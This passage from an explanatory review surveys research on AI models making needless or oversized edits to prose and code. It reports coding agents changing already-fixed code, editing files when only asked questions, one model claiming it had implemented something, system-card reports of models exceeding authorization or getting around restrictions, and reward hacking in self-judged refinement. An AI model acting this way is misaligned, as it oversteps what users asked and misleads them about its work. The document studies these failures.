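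Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that one more revision could realistically make things worse on average. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang also checked the results on 600 other items. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements. In another experiment, the model started from an already competent instruction and used 16 test items. On two tasks, measured accuracy rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on those 16 items, but changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points on the other items.

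However, stricter acceptance rules didn't help over whole runs. A version of the rule above ended about 2 points below simply keeping any version that scored better, though the difference could be chance. Hu and Tang tentatively suggest that the current version was often kept because of a lucky score on the same test items, so later rewrites already have a high score to beat. The +4 rule is right for a single decision when all three quantities are known, but in a long loop the assistant may have to estimate them from very little data.

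In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), a small model answered factual questions, criticized and revised its answers, and scored each draft. On 60 questions, the first drafts averaged 0.700 and the sixth drafts 0.670. Picking each question's highest-scoring draft afterwards gave 0.785, but no measurement available while the loop was running identified that draft. Part of this apparent gain is probably the optimizer's curse again, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. The answers were also short enough that one draft often sufficed, so longer texts might benefit more from revision.

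### The reader's time, the author's voice and trust

In Hammar and colleagues' test, *c* was the price of running the model, at most a cent per round. For the grant abstract, *c* is mostly the time the researcher spends checking the new version, which they spend even if they keep the original.

Counting the researcher's time lowers both thresholds. If checking a revision subtracts another 0.03 from its value, the total subtracted is 0.05. The threshold then falls from 0.8 to 0.5 if the better version is kept, and from 0.4 to 0.25 if the revision replaces the draft. When the total reaches 0.10, no draft is worth revising, because even a successful revision adds no more than is subtracted.

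*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) measured some of this burden at a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Code changes written by AI took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance. Over the same period, the share of all changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%.

Skipping the check can waste more time than it saves. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), trusting drafts too readily saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. *Counting the Bandages* counted each such error as 600 minutes lost, so the average loss from errors was 135 minutes per brief. But in Shrivastava's loop, having an automatic judge score every round used more than twice as much text as simply running all six rounds, and the answers were no better.

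A change can also make the researcher trust the text less. They know why each sentence of their own abstract is there, but have to work that out for a sentence the assistant wrote. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 people who review code and found that they divide their time quite differently when the author is an AI. The paper attributes this mainly to a change in how reviewers become confident that the work is sound. Zhang's suggestion to give damage more weight than repair is one way to include trust in the calculation. If the researcher minds a loss of 0.10 twice as much as they value a gain of 0.10, the replacement threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.27, before counting review time.

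The effect of another revision on voice is harder to estimate, because much of the voice may be lost in the first round. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had models revise scientific prose repeatedly. The changes started large and shrank to small rewordings, which fits the idea that the text was moving towards a style the model tends to produce. The paper proposes stopping once the changes become small. This would avoid some pointless rounds, but small changes show only that the model has little left to alter, and by then the abstract may no longer sound like the researcher.

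### Prose without a reliable score

All these calculations need a score, so the model fails for much ordinary writing, which can't be scored reliably during revision. A loop can use a test suite to check whether a program works and how fast it runs. For a grant abstract, the score that matters is the panel's opinion, which arrives after the deadline, and the panel's members may disagree. Even one reader may be unable to say how much clarity would justify a small loss of precision.

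Developers can ask a model for a score instead, but the stopping point then depends on how that model judges quality. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) put stories through five rounds of writing and editing. Scores rose only slowly after the third round, and the paper infers from this that the best stopping point lies within the five. But the critics were also models, so human readers might have stopped earlier or later. When *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used one model to both write and judge essays, the model's scores drifted away from those given by people using the same criteria.

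An assistant can use the formulas even with only rough estimates of these quantities, because some edits are much easier to judge than others. It can verify, for example, that an abstract gives two different sample sizes, or runs to 212 words when the funder allows 200. Suppose that being able to verify the fault reduces the standard deviation of the judge's error from 4 to 0.5, and the rest of the example stays the same. The measured gain an edit needs falls from 4 to about 0.06, so almost any apparent improvement is worth making.

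Rewording a sound sentence is the opposite case. Suppose the possible rewordings have an average effect of −0.1 and a standard deviation of only 0.5, while the judge's error is still 4. An edit would then need a measured gain of 6.4. The assistant should demand more evidence for a rewording than for the riskier edits in the earlier example, because the judge can hardly tell a good rewording from a bad one.

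## Needless and oversized edits in code

The clearest evidence of over-editing comes from computer code. Most of this evidence concerns language models that repair programs, including coding agents. *Coding agents*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are assistants that can search a project's files, run commands and change the code themselves. An agent combines a model with a *harness*, the software that gives the model access to the files and commands.

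### Bug reports about code that already works

Software projects collect many reports of bugs that someone has since fixed. An agent that receives one should check the code, find that it works and leave it alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tests whether agents do this, using FixedBench, a benchmark built from 200 real bug reports in open-source Python projects. In the main test, the developers' fix is already in place when the agent starts, so the right response is to leave the code unchanged. The agent may add tests or edit comments and documentation, but any other change to the code counts as a needless edit.

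The benchmark covered five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B) in four harnesses. The models made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the fix was the latest entry in the project's change history and the agent could run the project's tests straight away. Without the history and the ready-made set-up, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code unchanged in 52.5% of cases, down from 60.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.0%, down from 65.0%. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the models have an *action bias*, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be right.

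FixedBench can start an agent from three states of the code:

- **Novel:** the bug is still there, as in ordinary tests of coding agents.
- **Partly fixed:** a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, has tried to fix the bug and failed.
- **Resolved:** the correct fix is in place.

An agent with good judgment would edit novel and partly fixed code and leave resolved code alone.

There are also four prompts. The default contains only the bug report. The others add a request to edit the code, an instruction to reproduce the bug (trigger it by running the code) before fixing it, or an instruction to reproduce the bug and make no changes if it is gone. On resolved code, the prompts had very different effects.

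| Prompt | Correct no-change answers, GPT-5.4 mini | Correct no-change answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report alone | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Request to edit the code | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 88.5% | 80.5% |

Asking for a check made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both models improved only when the prompt also allowed them to stop. This permission didn't make them worse at fixing novel bugs. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 65.5% of them when allowed to stop and 60.8% when given only the bug report, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved about 72% either way.

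### The price of permission on partly fixed code

When code still needs work, permission to change nothing makes models more likely to leave it alone. On 150 partly fixed tasks, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged 77.3% of the time by default and 93.6% of the time with permission. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 70.7% and 81.3%.

Both models left broken code alone at least as often as working code. By default, GPT-5.4 mini made no change to 77.3% of the partly fixed programs and 60.5% of the resolved ones. The comparison is rough because the partly fixed programs include only bugs that GPT-5 nano had failed to fix, which are probably harder to spot. Still, a model that could distinguish working code from broken code would leave the working code alone far more often. The models may have treated a recent attempt at a fix as a sign that the bug was gone.

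The number of actual repairs hardly changed, because there were few to begin with. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 5.3% of the partly fixed tasks by default and 2.9% with permission, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5 nano's failed fix lowered the rate far more, since GPT-5.4 mini resolved 24.4% of the same tasks without it.

Taken at face value, these figures favour giving permission. In a project with equal numbers of resolved and partly fixed reports, permission would prevent about twelve needless edits by GPT-5.4 mini for every repair lost. But as with the grant abstract, a missed fix may do more harm than a needless edit, because a false report that a bug is gone may stop others from looking for it.

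### What agents do when the bug is gone

An agent may make a needless edit because it never noticed that the bug was gone, or it may notice and edit anyway. To separate these cases, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the actions in Claude Sonnet 4.6's logs. GPT-5.4's labels agreed only moderately with human labels, so the resulting percentages are approximate.

When given only the bug report, Claude explicitly acknowledged the existing fix in 90.8% of the runs where it correctly made no change, but in only 25.7% of the runs where it made a needless edit. In about three quarters of the runs with needless edits, then, Claude never recognized that the bug was gone. It often skipped obvious checks, looking at the project's history in 31.4% of the runs with needless edits, compared with 63.8% of the others. It was also less likely to try to reproduce the bug first.

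When instructed to reproduce the bug, Claude recognized the existing fix in 79.5% of all runs, up from 68.0%, but its rate of no-change answers barely moved, from 65.0% to 65.5%. So in at least 14% of runs, it acknowledged that the bug was gone and still changed the code. Permission to stop hardly affected how often Claude recognized the fix (81.0%), but it raised the rate of no-change answers to 80.5%. Compared with a plain instruction to check, permission helped mostly by making Claude more likely to leave the code alone after recognizing the fix.

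In 87.1% of the default runs with needless edits, Claude fixed another problem similar to the reported one. In 47.1%, it made a change that had no effect on what the program did. FixedBench doesn't check whether the other problems were real, so a few of the edits it counts as needless could have been useful. But agents can also invent problems. In an earlier pilot by ETH SRI, the research group behind FixedBench, the model GLM-5 found that a previous change had already fixed the reported bug. It then imagined a bug in unrelated code and changed that code without testing whether the change did anything.

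Claude also added a test for the reported bug in 69.2% of the runs that ended correctly, compared with 41.4% of the runs with needless edits. Adding a test doesn't change the working code and alerts developers if the bug returns, so it is a much safer response to a stale report.

### Repairs larger than the fault

FixedBench records whether an agent changed the code but not how much. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured the size of repairs by planting faults in 400 short Python functions. A fault might turn "less than" into "less than or equal to", make a loop run once too often or reverse the order of a sort. Each function received one or two faults, which had to make it fail its tests. Undoing the faults gives a known minimal repair of at most two lines.

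The measure they used is *excess edit distance*:

excess edit distance = *d*(model, buggy) − *d*(gold, buggy)

Here "buggy" is the faulty program, "gold" is the program after the minimal repair, and "model" is the program the model returns. The distance *d* between two programs is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer program. Tokens are units of code such as names, numbers and operators.

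Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong. The minimal repair has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model replaces 20 tokens, its distance is 0.20 and the excess is 0.19. If it corrects the wrong token and adds 100 new ones, its distance is 101/200 and the excess is about 0.50. An excess of zero means that the repair is as small as the minimal one. Zhu and colleagues averaged the measure over repairs that passed the tests, so a model couldn't score well by leaving the bug in place. (Three experienced developers mostly agreed with the measure when they compared pairs of repairs.)

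One of the functions had an off-by-one error in a single boundary, and changing one line made it pass all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled the function's curves. The repaired function also passed all five tests. Among the models whose repairs passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

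The default request ended with "Fix and complete my function." Zhu and colleagues also tried a *preservation instruction*, which added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". They compared the two requests in 50 settings, counting a model with extended reasoning and the same model without it as two settings. The individual models below ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Tests passed, default | Excess, default | Tests passed, with preservation instruction | Excess, with preservation instruction |
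|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

By default, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired more functions than GPT-5.5 with less than a quarter of the excess, so correct repairs don't require large edits. The preservation instruction cut the average excess by about a third, and the share of functions that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Stricter wording can reduce the excess by more. A limit of three edited lines cut the excess of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.123 to 0.024, and the model passed about as many tests as before.

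Very large rewrites were uncommon. In a larger set of 8,195 successful repairs by five leading models, about a third were no bigger than the minimal repair, and about 6% had an excess of 0.5 or more. Faults in list positions and boundaries tended to produce the largest edits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat this kind of fault as a sign of a deeper problem, such as a missing input check, and so suspect the surrounding code too.

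*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found a similar pattern using *edit precision*, which is roughly the share of a model's edited lines that were needed to fix a planted bug and did fix it. All the models were told to edit as little as possible. On programs with one-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1% of the time with an edit precision of 39.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, 75.7%, with a precision of 71.8%. These figures exclude programs that nearly all the models repaired perfectly, so over-editing looks somewhat worse than it would on a typical mix of bugs.

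Newer models did better on a set with longer bugs and larger files, but the differences between them remained. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84.3% of the programs with a precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 85.1% with a precision of 77.8%. Letting models try again after a failure, with or without the test results, increased the number of working programs but not the precision of the edits. A model can use tests to check that its repair works, but passing them gives it no reason to prefer the smaller of two working repairs.

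### The case for defensive additions

Zhu and colleagues sorted the 530 successful repairs with an excess of 0.5 or more by what the unnecessary code did. GPT-5.5 labeled the repairs, and each could receive more than one label.

| Kind of over-edit | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization: adding broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Handling several new input formats when one condition was wrong |
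| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again instead of patching it | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift: changing the function's output or side effects | 34.7% | Writing one long list instead of a separate record on each line |
| Feature accretion: adding extras to plots or reports | 23.6% | Adding an extra curve, a legend and a grid to a plot |
| Dependency fallback: adding backup data or resources | 3.2% | Adding a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

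Contract drift is probably the most dangerous of these. If an edit changes the function's output to one long list, another program that reads that output line by line will stop working, even though the function still passes its own tests.

Defensive generalization is the easiest to justify. Real users leave fields empty and enter text in number fields, and five tests can't cover everything they might do. A careful engineer who noticed that a function would crash on a missing value might well add a check. On this view, GPT-5.4's 60 lines could be worth having, and a measure that compares them with a one-line repair penalizes the model for anticipating problems.

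Some large edits are sound. Of 100 successful repairs with high excess that a person inspected, 17 were valid alternative fixes, 79 contained unnecessary edits and 4 were unclear. In a manual check for *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, only 1.9% of the working repairs with extra edits had low precision because they fixed real bugs that the reference solution had missed, while 9.8% added redundant checks and 66.8% altered code that was already correct. Extra edits may be more beneficial in old commercial software, which is likely to contain more hidden bugs than benchmark solutions that already pass their tests.

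Additions can also introduce bugs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined failed repairs that were partly correct, and in 39.2% of them the model had fixed every planted bug but created new errors. Even a check that works may change behaviour that someone relies on. Suppose a function adds up invoices and stops with an error when an amount is missing. If a new check skips the missing amount, the function no longer crashes, but it may report too low a total without warning. Which behaviour is better depends on how the business uses the total, which can't be determined from the function alone.

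Here too, an agent can make the one-line repair and report the possible weakness without changing anything else. But when the user asks for robust code, or the function handles input from strangers on the internet, the code needs the checks to meet the standard, so the agent should write them.

### Changes that nobody requested

In FixedBench and in Zhu and colleagues' study, the agent had at least received a bug report or a request for a fix, but models also change things that the task gives them no reason to touch. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write the missing code for functions that came with a written description. GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness altered the description in 59.3% of these tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code did so in 2.2%. Both models date from 2025, but the large gap suggests that this behavior depends heavily on the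 model and its harness.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether newer models edit files when nobody has asked for a change. They stopped 100 real programming sessions partway through and had another model take the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

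These counts would be lower by FixedBench's standard, which ignores edits to comments and documents. Some users also hinted at a complaint in their questions. One asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback and whether the design would create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed with both criticisms and edited three files. The user may well have wanted a correction, but an answer alone would have let them decide first. Kimi K3 also made a change that the user had never mentioned.

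Developers now describe related behaviour in the reports they publish with new models, often called *system cards*. Lim and Neo quote three from 2026. Moonshot describes "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request. OpenAI reports cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the user's authorization in order to keep a task running. Anthropic reports rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions to reach a user's goal. The examples from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly involve permissions and security, so they are only indirect evidence about needless edits.

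There have been signs of improvement since then. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found this model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a different problem developers may see, in which a coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it. This would leave the original code intact but give the project two copies to maintain. A small edit to the existing code would have been better, so it isn't always useful to leave old code unchanged.

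### Are the instructions at fault?

The large effect of prompts suggests another explanation for over-editing, which is that people give agents the wrong instructions and the agents follow them. Doug Seven, who builds AI coding tools, makes this argument in *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are*. He compares an agent to a junior engineer who is told to fix a bug and changes something even if the code works, because coming back with nothing feels like failure. The same engineer may say the code looks fine if asked to review it and decide whether it needs a change. Seven's evidence is ETH SRI's pilot, which used partly different tasks from FixedBench. In the pilot, GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct no-change answers rose from 24% to 77% when the prompt allowed it to leave the code alone.

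*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives Seven some further support. It tested agents on projects whose instruction files conflicted with the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. After the researchers added one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code, Codex CLI rewrote none of it.

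Even so, the instructions explain only part of the problem. FixedBench's default prompt contains no added instruction to edit anything, and Lim and Neo's simulated users only asked questions, yet agents changed code in both tests. (The word "complete" in Zhu and colleagues' default request, however, could invite additions.) Models also respond very differently to the same words. Claude Code never rewrote existing code to match the out-of-date files, with or without the extra sentence. GPT-5.5 with the preservation instruction still had more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it. In ETH SRI's pilot, success correlated with a model's tendency to push back against nonsensical requests, as measured by another benchmark, but not with its coding ability.

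The results on partly fixed code are even harder for Seven to explain. He concludes from the jump to 77% that the ability was already there and better framing released it. If so, permission to stop should have increased no-change answers only on working code, but it increased them on broken code too. In the pilot, too, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 94% of cases where an earlier fix was wrong. Permission seems to have made the models more willing to stop but no better at judging when they should.

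Explicit limits in a prompt can also hide an agent's poor judgment. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks that counted unrequested actions of all kinds. Claude Code took such actions in 0.0% of cases when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the prompt did not. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that stating the limits tests whether an agent can match its actions to the wording, when the real task is to infer those limits.

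Seven accepts that today's models don't reliably notice a mistaken premise and that better training will help. Gloaguen and colleagues put more of the blame on training, because most training tasks need a change, and Zhu and colleagues found that training can also teach a model to make smaller repairs. Until models improve, a team that sends many old bug reports to an agent has good reason to follow Seven's advice and tell the agent that it may change nothing. The advice is less useful to someone who asks for a fix without knowing that a colleague made it yesterday. That person has no reason to mention the possibility, so the agent has to discover the existing fix and stop without being told that it may.

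## Over-correction and needless rewriting in prose

Showing that an edit was needless is harder in prose than in code, because prose has no tests to run. The best measurements come from *grammatical error correction*, a task in which a program corrects sentences that may contain mistakes, often written by language learners. Researchers compare the program's edits with those of human annotators, and they call needless edits *over-correction*.

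### Minimal edits and fluency edits

A *minimal edit* corrects a clear error in grammar, spelling or punctuation and leaves the rest of the wording alone. A *fluency edit* makes a sentence read better, whether or not it contained an error. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) gives the example of a learner who wrote "when the semester start" and added that students "can not get away from" the beach and travelling. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, changed "start" to "starts", which is a minimal edit. It also contracted "can not", put an article before "beach" and replaced the British spelling "travelling" with the American one. The human annotator made only the first of these changes, plus one that the model missed.

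Large language models often make fluency edits even when someone asks only for corrections. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) reports that these models find many errors but also change a lot of other text, while smaller models trained specifically for correction make fewer wrong changes but miss more errors.

One likely reason for over-correction is that a language model usually rewrites the whole sentence, so it can depart from the original at every word, and its training favours common wording. Many older programs mark the words that need changing and keep the rest by default. The request may also be too vague. "Correct the grammatical errors" leaves the model to decide what counts as an error, and *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) points out that asking for "minimal edits" has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify which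 edits are allowed.

### Scoring a light editor and a heavy one

*Precision* (*P*) is the share of a program's edits that are right, and *recall* (*R*) is the share of the errors that it fixes. Needless edits lower precision and missed fixes lower recall. The usual score in this field combines the two but gives precision more weight:

F<sub>0.5</sub> = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

Suppose a text has 10 errors. A light editor makes 6 edits and gets 5 right, while a heavy editor makes 20 and gets 9 right.

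| | Precision | Recall | F<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light editor | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Heavy editor | 9/20 = 0.45 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.50 |

The light editor scores clearly higher despite missing half the errors. If precision and recall had equal weight, the two would score almost the same, at 0.63 and 0.60. For a given number of right edits, one wrong edit lowers F<sub>0.5</sub> by as much as four missed errors. That seems reasonable for a learner's essay, where a missed comma does little harm. It would be a poor weighting for a grant abstract that gives two different sample sizes, because F<sub>0.5</sub> counts missing that error the same as missing the comma.

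Recall is undefined for an error-free text because there are no errors to find. Precision is zero if the editor changes anything and undefined if it changes nothing. An editor that correctly leaves a single sound text alone therefore can't get credit under F<sub>0.5</sub>. Benchmarks get around this by pooling the edits from thousands of sentences. A needless edit to a sound sentence then lowers the overall precision, but leaving the sentence alone doesn't directly raise the score.

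### Narrower prompts and larger batches

Karpo and Chernodub tried to make seven models edit less by changing only the prompt and the number of sentences they sent at once. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the texts were English essays, mainly by learners. (The scores below are out of 100.)

The models first received a plain request to fix grammar and spelling, then a prompt to make "MINIMAL, PRECISE edits" and not to paraphrase. The second prompt raised F<sub>0.5</sub> by 1.1 to 10.9 points for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, whose score hardly changed. But recall fell by 6 to 22 points, meaning the models left more real errors uncorrected. Adding eight examples of corrected sentences restored part of the lost recall for six of the seven models.

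The next addition was a list of 25 kinds of error, such as a wrong article or a missing comma, with a rule against any other change. The list helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made the other four commercial models, including GPT-5.4, worse.

Sending more sentences at once had a more consistent effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 33.8% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 50.5% when it received 120 together. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, the figure rose from 43.8% to 80.7%. Larger batches raised precision and lowered recall, and about 15 sentences gave the best balance for the three strongest models. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a model given more text has less attention left for stylistic changes, but they haven't tested this. Someone who wants only corrections should probably submit a whole page rather than one sentence at a time.

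Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on the test essays with the best prompt and a batch of 15, against 78.70 for the best single model fine-tuned for the task. For that prompt, Claude Opus 4.6, with guidance from the researchers, had replaced the list of 25 errors with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, plus five examples, one of which needed no edit. Gemini's precision was 82.29, which implies a recall of about 66, so it still missed roughly a third of the errors.

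### Voting on individual edits

Goto and colleagues filtered the model's output instead of changing the prompt. Their method has a model correct the same sentence eight times, splits each version into separate edits, and keeps only the edits that appear in at least τ of the eight. A correction such as "start" to "starts" should appear nearly every time because there are few other ways to fix the error. Any particular rewording meant to make a sentence smoother should appear less often, since there are many ways to do that.

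The threshold τ sets the balance between needless edits and missed fixes. Suppose a model's attempts are independent, and it makes a real correction in 90% of them and a needless rewording in 40%.

| Votes required | Chance that the correction survives | Chance that the rewording survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 4 of 8 | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 6 of 8 | 96% | 5% |
| 7 of 8 | 81% | 1% |
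| 8 of 8 | 43% | under 0.1% |

Up to six votes, a stricter threshold removes most of the needless edits at almost no cost. Beyond that, it mainly removes good ones. Where the best threshold lies depends on the text, so Goto and colleagues chose it for each benchmark using separate sentences. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after voting:

| Text | Votes required | Precision | Recall | F<sub>0.5</sub> |
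|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEB-G: web text with few errors | 8 | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |
| BEA-2019: essays with more errors | 6 | 52.3 → 66.9 | 61.6 → 51.5 | 54.0 → 63.1 |
| JFLEG: sentences that annotators also made more fluent | 3 | 65.6 → 67.2 | 59.8 → 59.2 | 64.3 → 65.4 |

On the web text, these percentages mean that for every 100 errors, voting lost about 28 correct fixes and avoided about 195 edits the annotators hadn't made, or about seven for each fix lost. On texts that needed many corrections, voting helped little and sometimes lowered scores. Qwen3-8B's score on German learners' texts, for example, fell from 55.5 to 48.7.

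Voting can't filter out a rewording that the model makes consistently. One that it makes 95% of the time would pass a unanimous vote in two cases out of three, more often than the real correction in the example. Something like this probably explains why precision on the web text was still only 37.9 when all eight versions had to agree. Voting also multiplies the computation needed. With a tuned prompt and batches of five sentences, Karpo and Chernodub got 68.8 from Qwen3-8B on the BEA-2019 test in a single run, about the same as the 68.7 it had reached by voting over eight versions.

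By contrast, Park and colleagues provoked over-correction on purpose. They told GPT-3.5, now an old model, to find as many errors as it could, then used a small trained model to compare its version with the original and undo the needless edits. On the BEA-2019 test, precision rose from 51.9 to 78.0, while recall fell only from 69.4 to 67.8. Voting had lowered Llama's recall by ten points on the same test, with a smaller gain in precision. So an editor can make fewer needless edits without missing many more errors, provided that some step in the process separates the needless edits from the needed ones.

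### When copying the draft wins

In open-ended revision, the editor may change anything that would improve the text, so comparing its edits with an annotator's corrections works less well. A simple alternative is to compare the editor with a program that returns every draft unchanged.

*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) compared models' edits with the unedited input on IteraTeR, a set of 364 sentences that people had revised. Returning the input unchanged scored 66.7 on a measure called SARI, higher than any of the models. The closest, an editing model called CoEdIT-large, scored 58.6. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, scored 22.9.

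SARI compares a revision with both the original and a human editor's version, and gives credit for keeping, adding and deleting the same words as the editor. If the editor changed only a few words, an unchanged copy gets most of the credit for keeping, and a good rewording that the editor didn't choose counts against the model. The result therefore doesn't prove that every revision was worse than the draft. On ERRANT F<sub>0.5</sub>, which scores only the edits, copying gets zero. On JFLEG, whose sentences have more problems, copying scored 40.5 on a measure of fluency and CoEdIT-large scored 59.4.

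In a test closer to the bug reports about code that already worked, Diab gave each model the human editor's finished version, with the same instruction as before, and counted how often the model returned it unchanged. On IteraTeR, Qwen2.5-1.5B never did, Qwen2.5-0.5B did 2% of the time, and SmolLM2-360M did 15% of the time. All three are small instruction-tuned models, and a larger model might do much better.

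Diab's own system, Reviser-Edit, moves a cursor through the draft and inserts or deletes words, so it keeps unchanged text without writing it out again. Making it easy to keep the author's words evidently doesn't teach a model when to make no edits. Reviser-Edit returned only 4% to 5% of the finished IteraTeR sentences unchanged, compared with 26% to 30% for a matched model that rewrote the whole text.

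### What polishing does to voice

Larger models change the style of a text in similar ways. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories, such as an account of a break-up, while preserving their meaning. All three models shifted each of the 13 style features he measured in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose from about 8 to 13 per story. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The revised stories also had fewer words like "because" and more phrases that look back on events from a distance.

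Replacing "improve" with "rewrite" made little difference. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. That request did more to limit what the models tend to add, such as emotional words, than to preserve what they tend to remove, such as "I" and "my".

The stories also became more alike. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its original among all 300 stories, using style alone. The matches were correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. The rewrites were also more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model, than the originals were, which fits the idea that models replace unusual wording with common wording.

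### What it does to meaning

Van Nuenen found that the rewrites mostly preserved the stories' content. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 for a story and its rewrite, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. But such a measure mainly reflects a text's topic, and a small edit can change what an author claims about it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and LLM revisions of 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after receiving an expert's comments, and the researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments. One student had concluded that the benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku, told to edit only the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added that the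 country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. This changed the student's doubt about whether to adopt the cars into a claim about when to adopt them.

The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own small revisions did, and mostly in the same direction rather than in many. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Conflicting instructions may explain some of this, since the experts' comments asked for changes in content as well as wording. But the comments can't explain all of it, because the shift in emotional language was larger without them. All three models were cheaper versions, and GPT-5 mini changed the essays far more than Claude Haiku did.

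### Errors in documents that models handle repeatedly

Polishing can also damage facts, and a reader is less likely to notice a wrong figure than a change of tone. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this kind of damage with tasks that can be undone. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges the files in a separate session. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so any difference is an error.

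After 20 such edits on documents from 52 fields of work, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. Most of the loss came from occasional large failures, in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. Someone who checked the first few edits and found them sound could therefore easily miss a large failure later on. The models did better on code than on prose, and Python was the only field in which most of them preserved nearly all the content.

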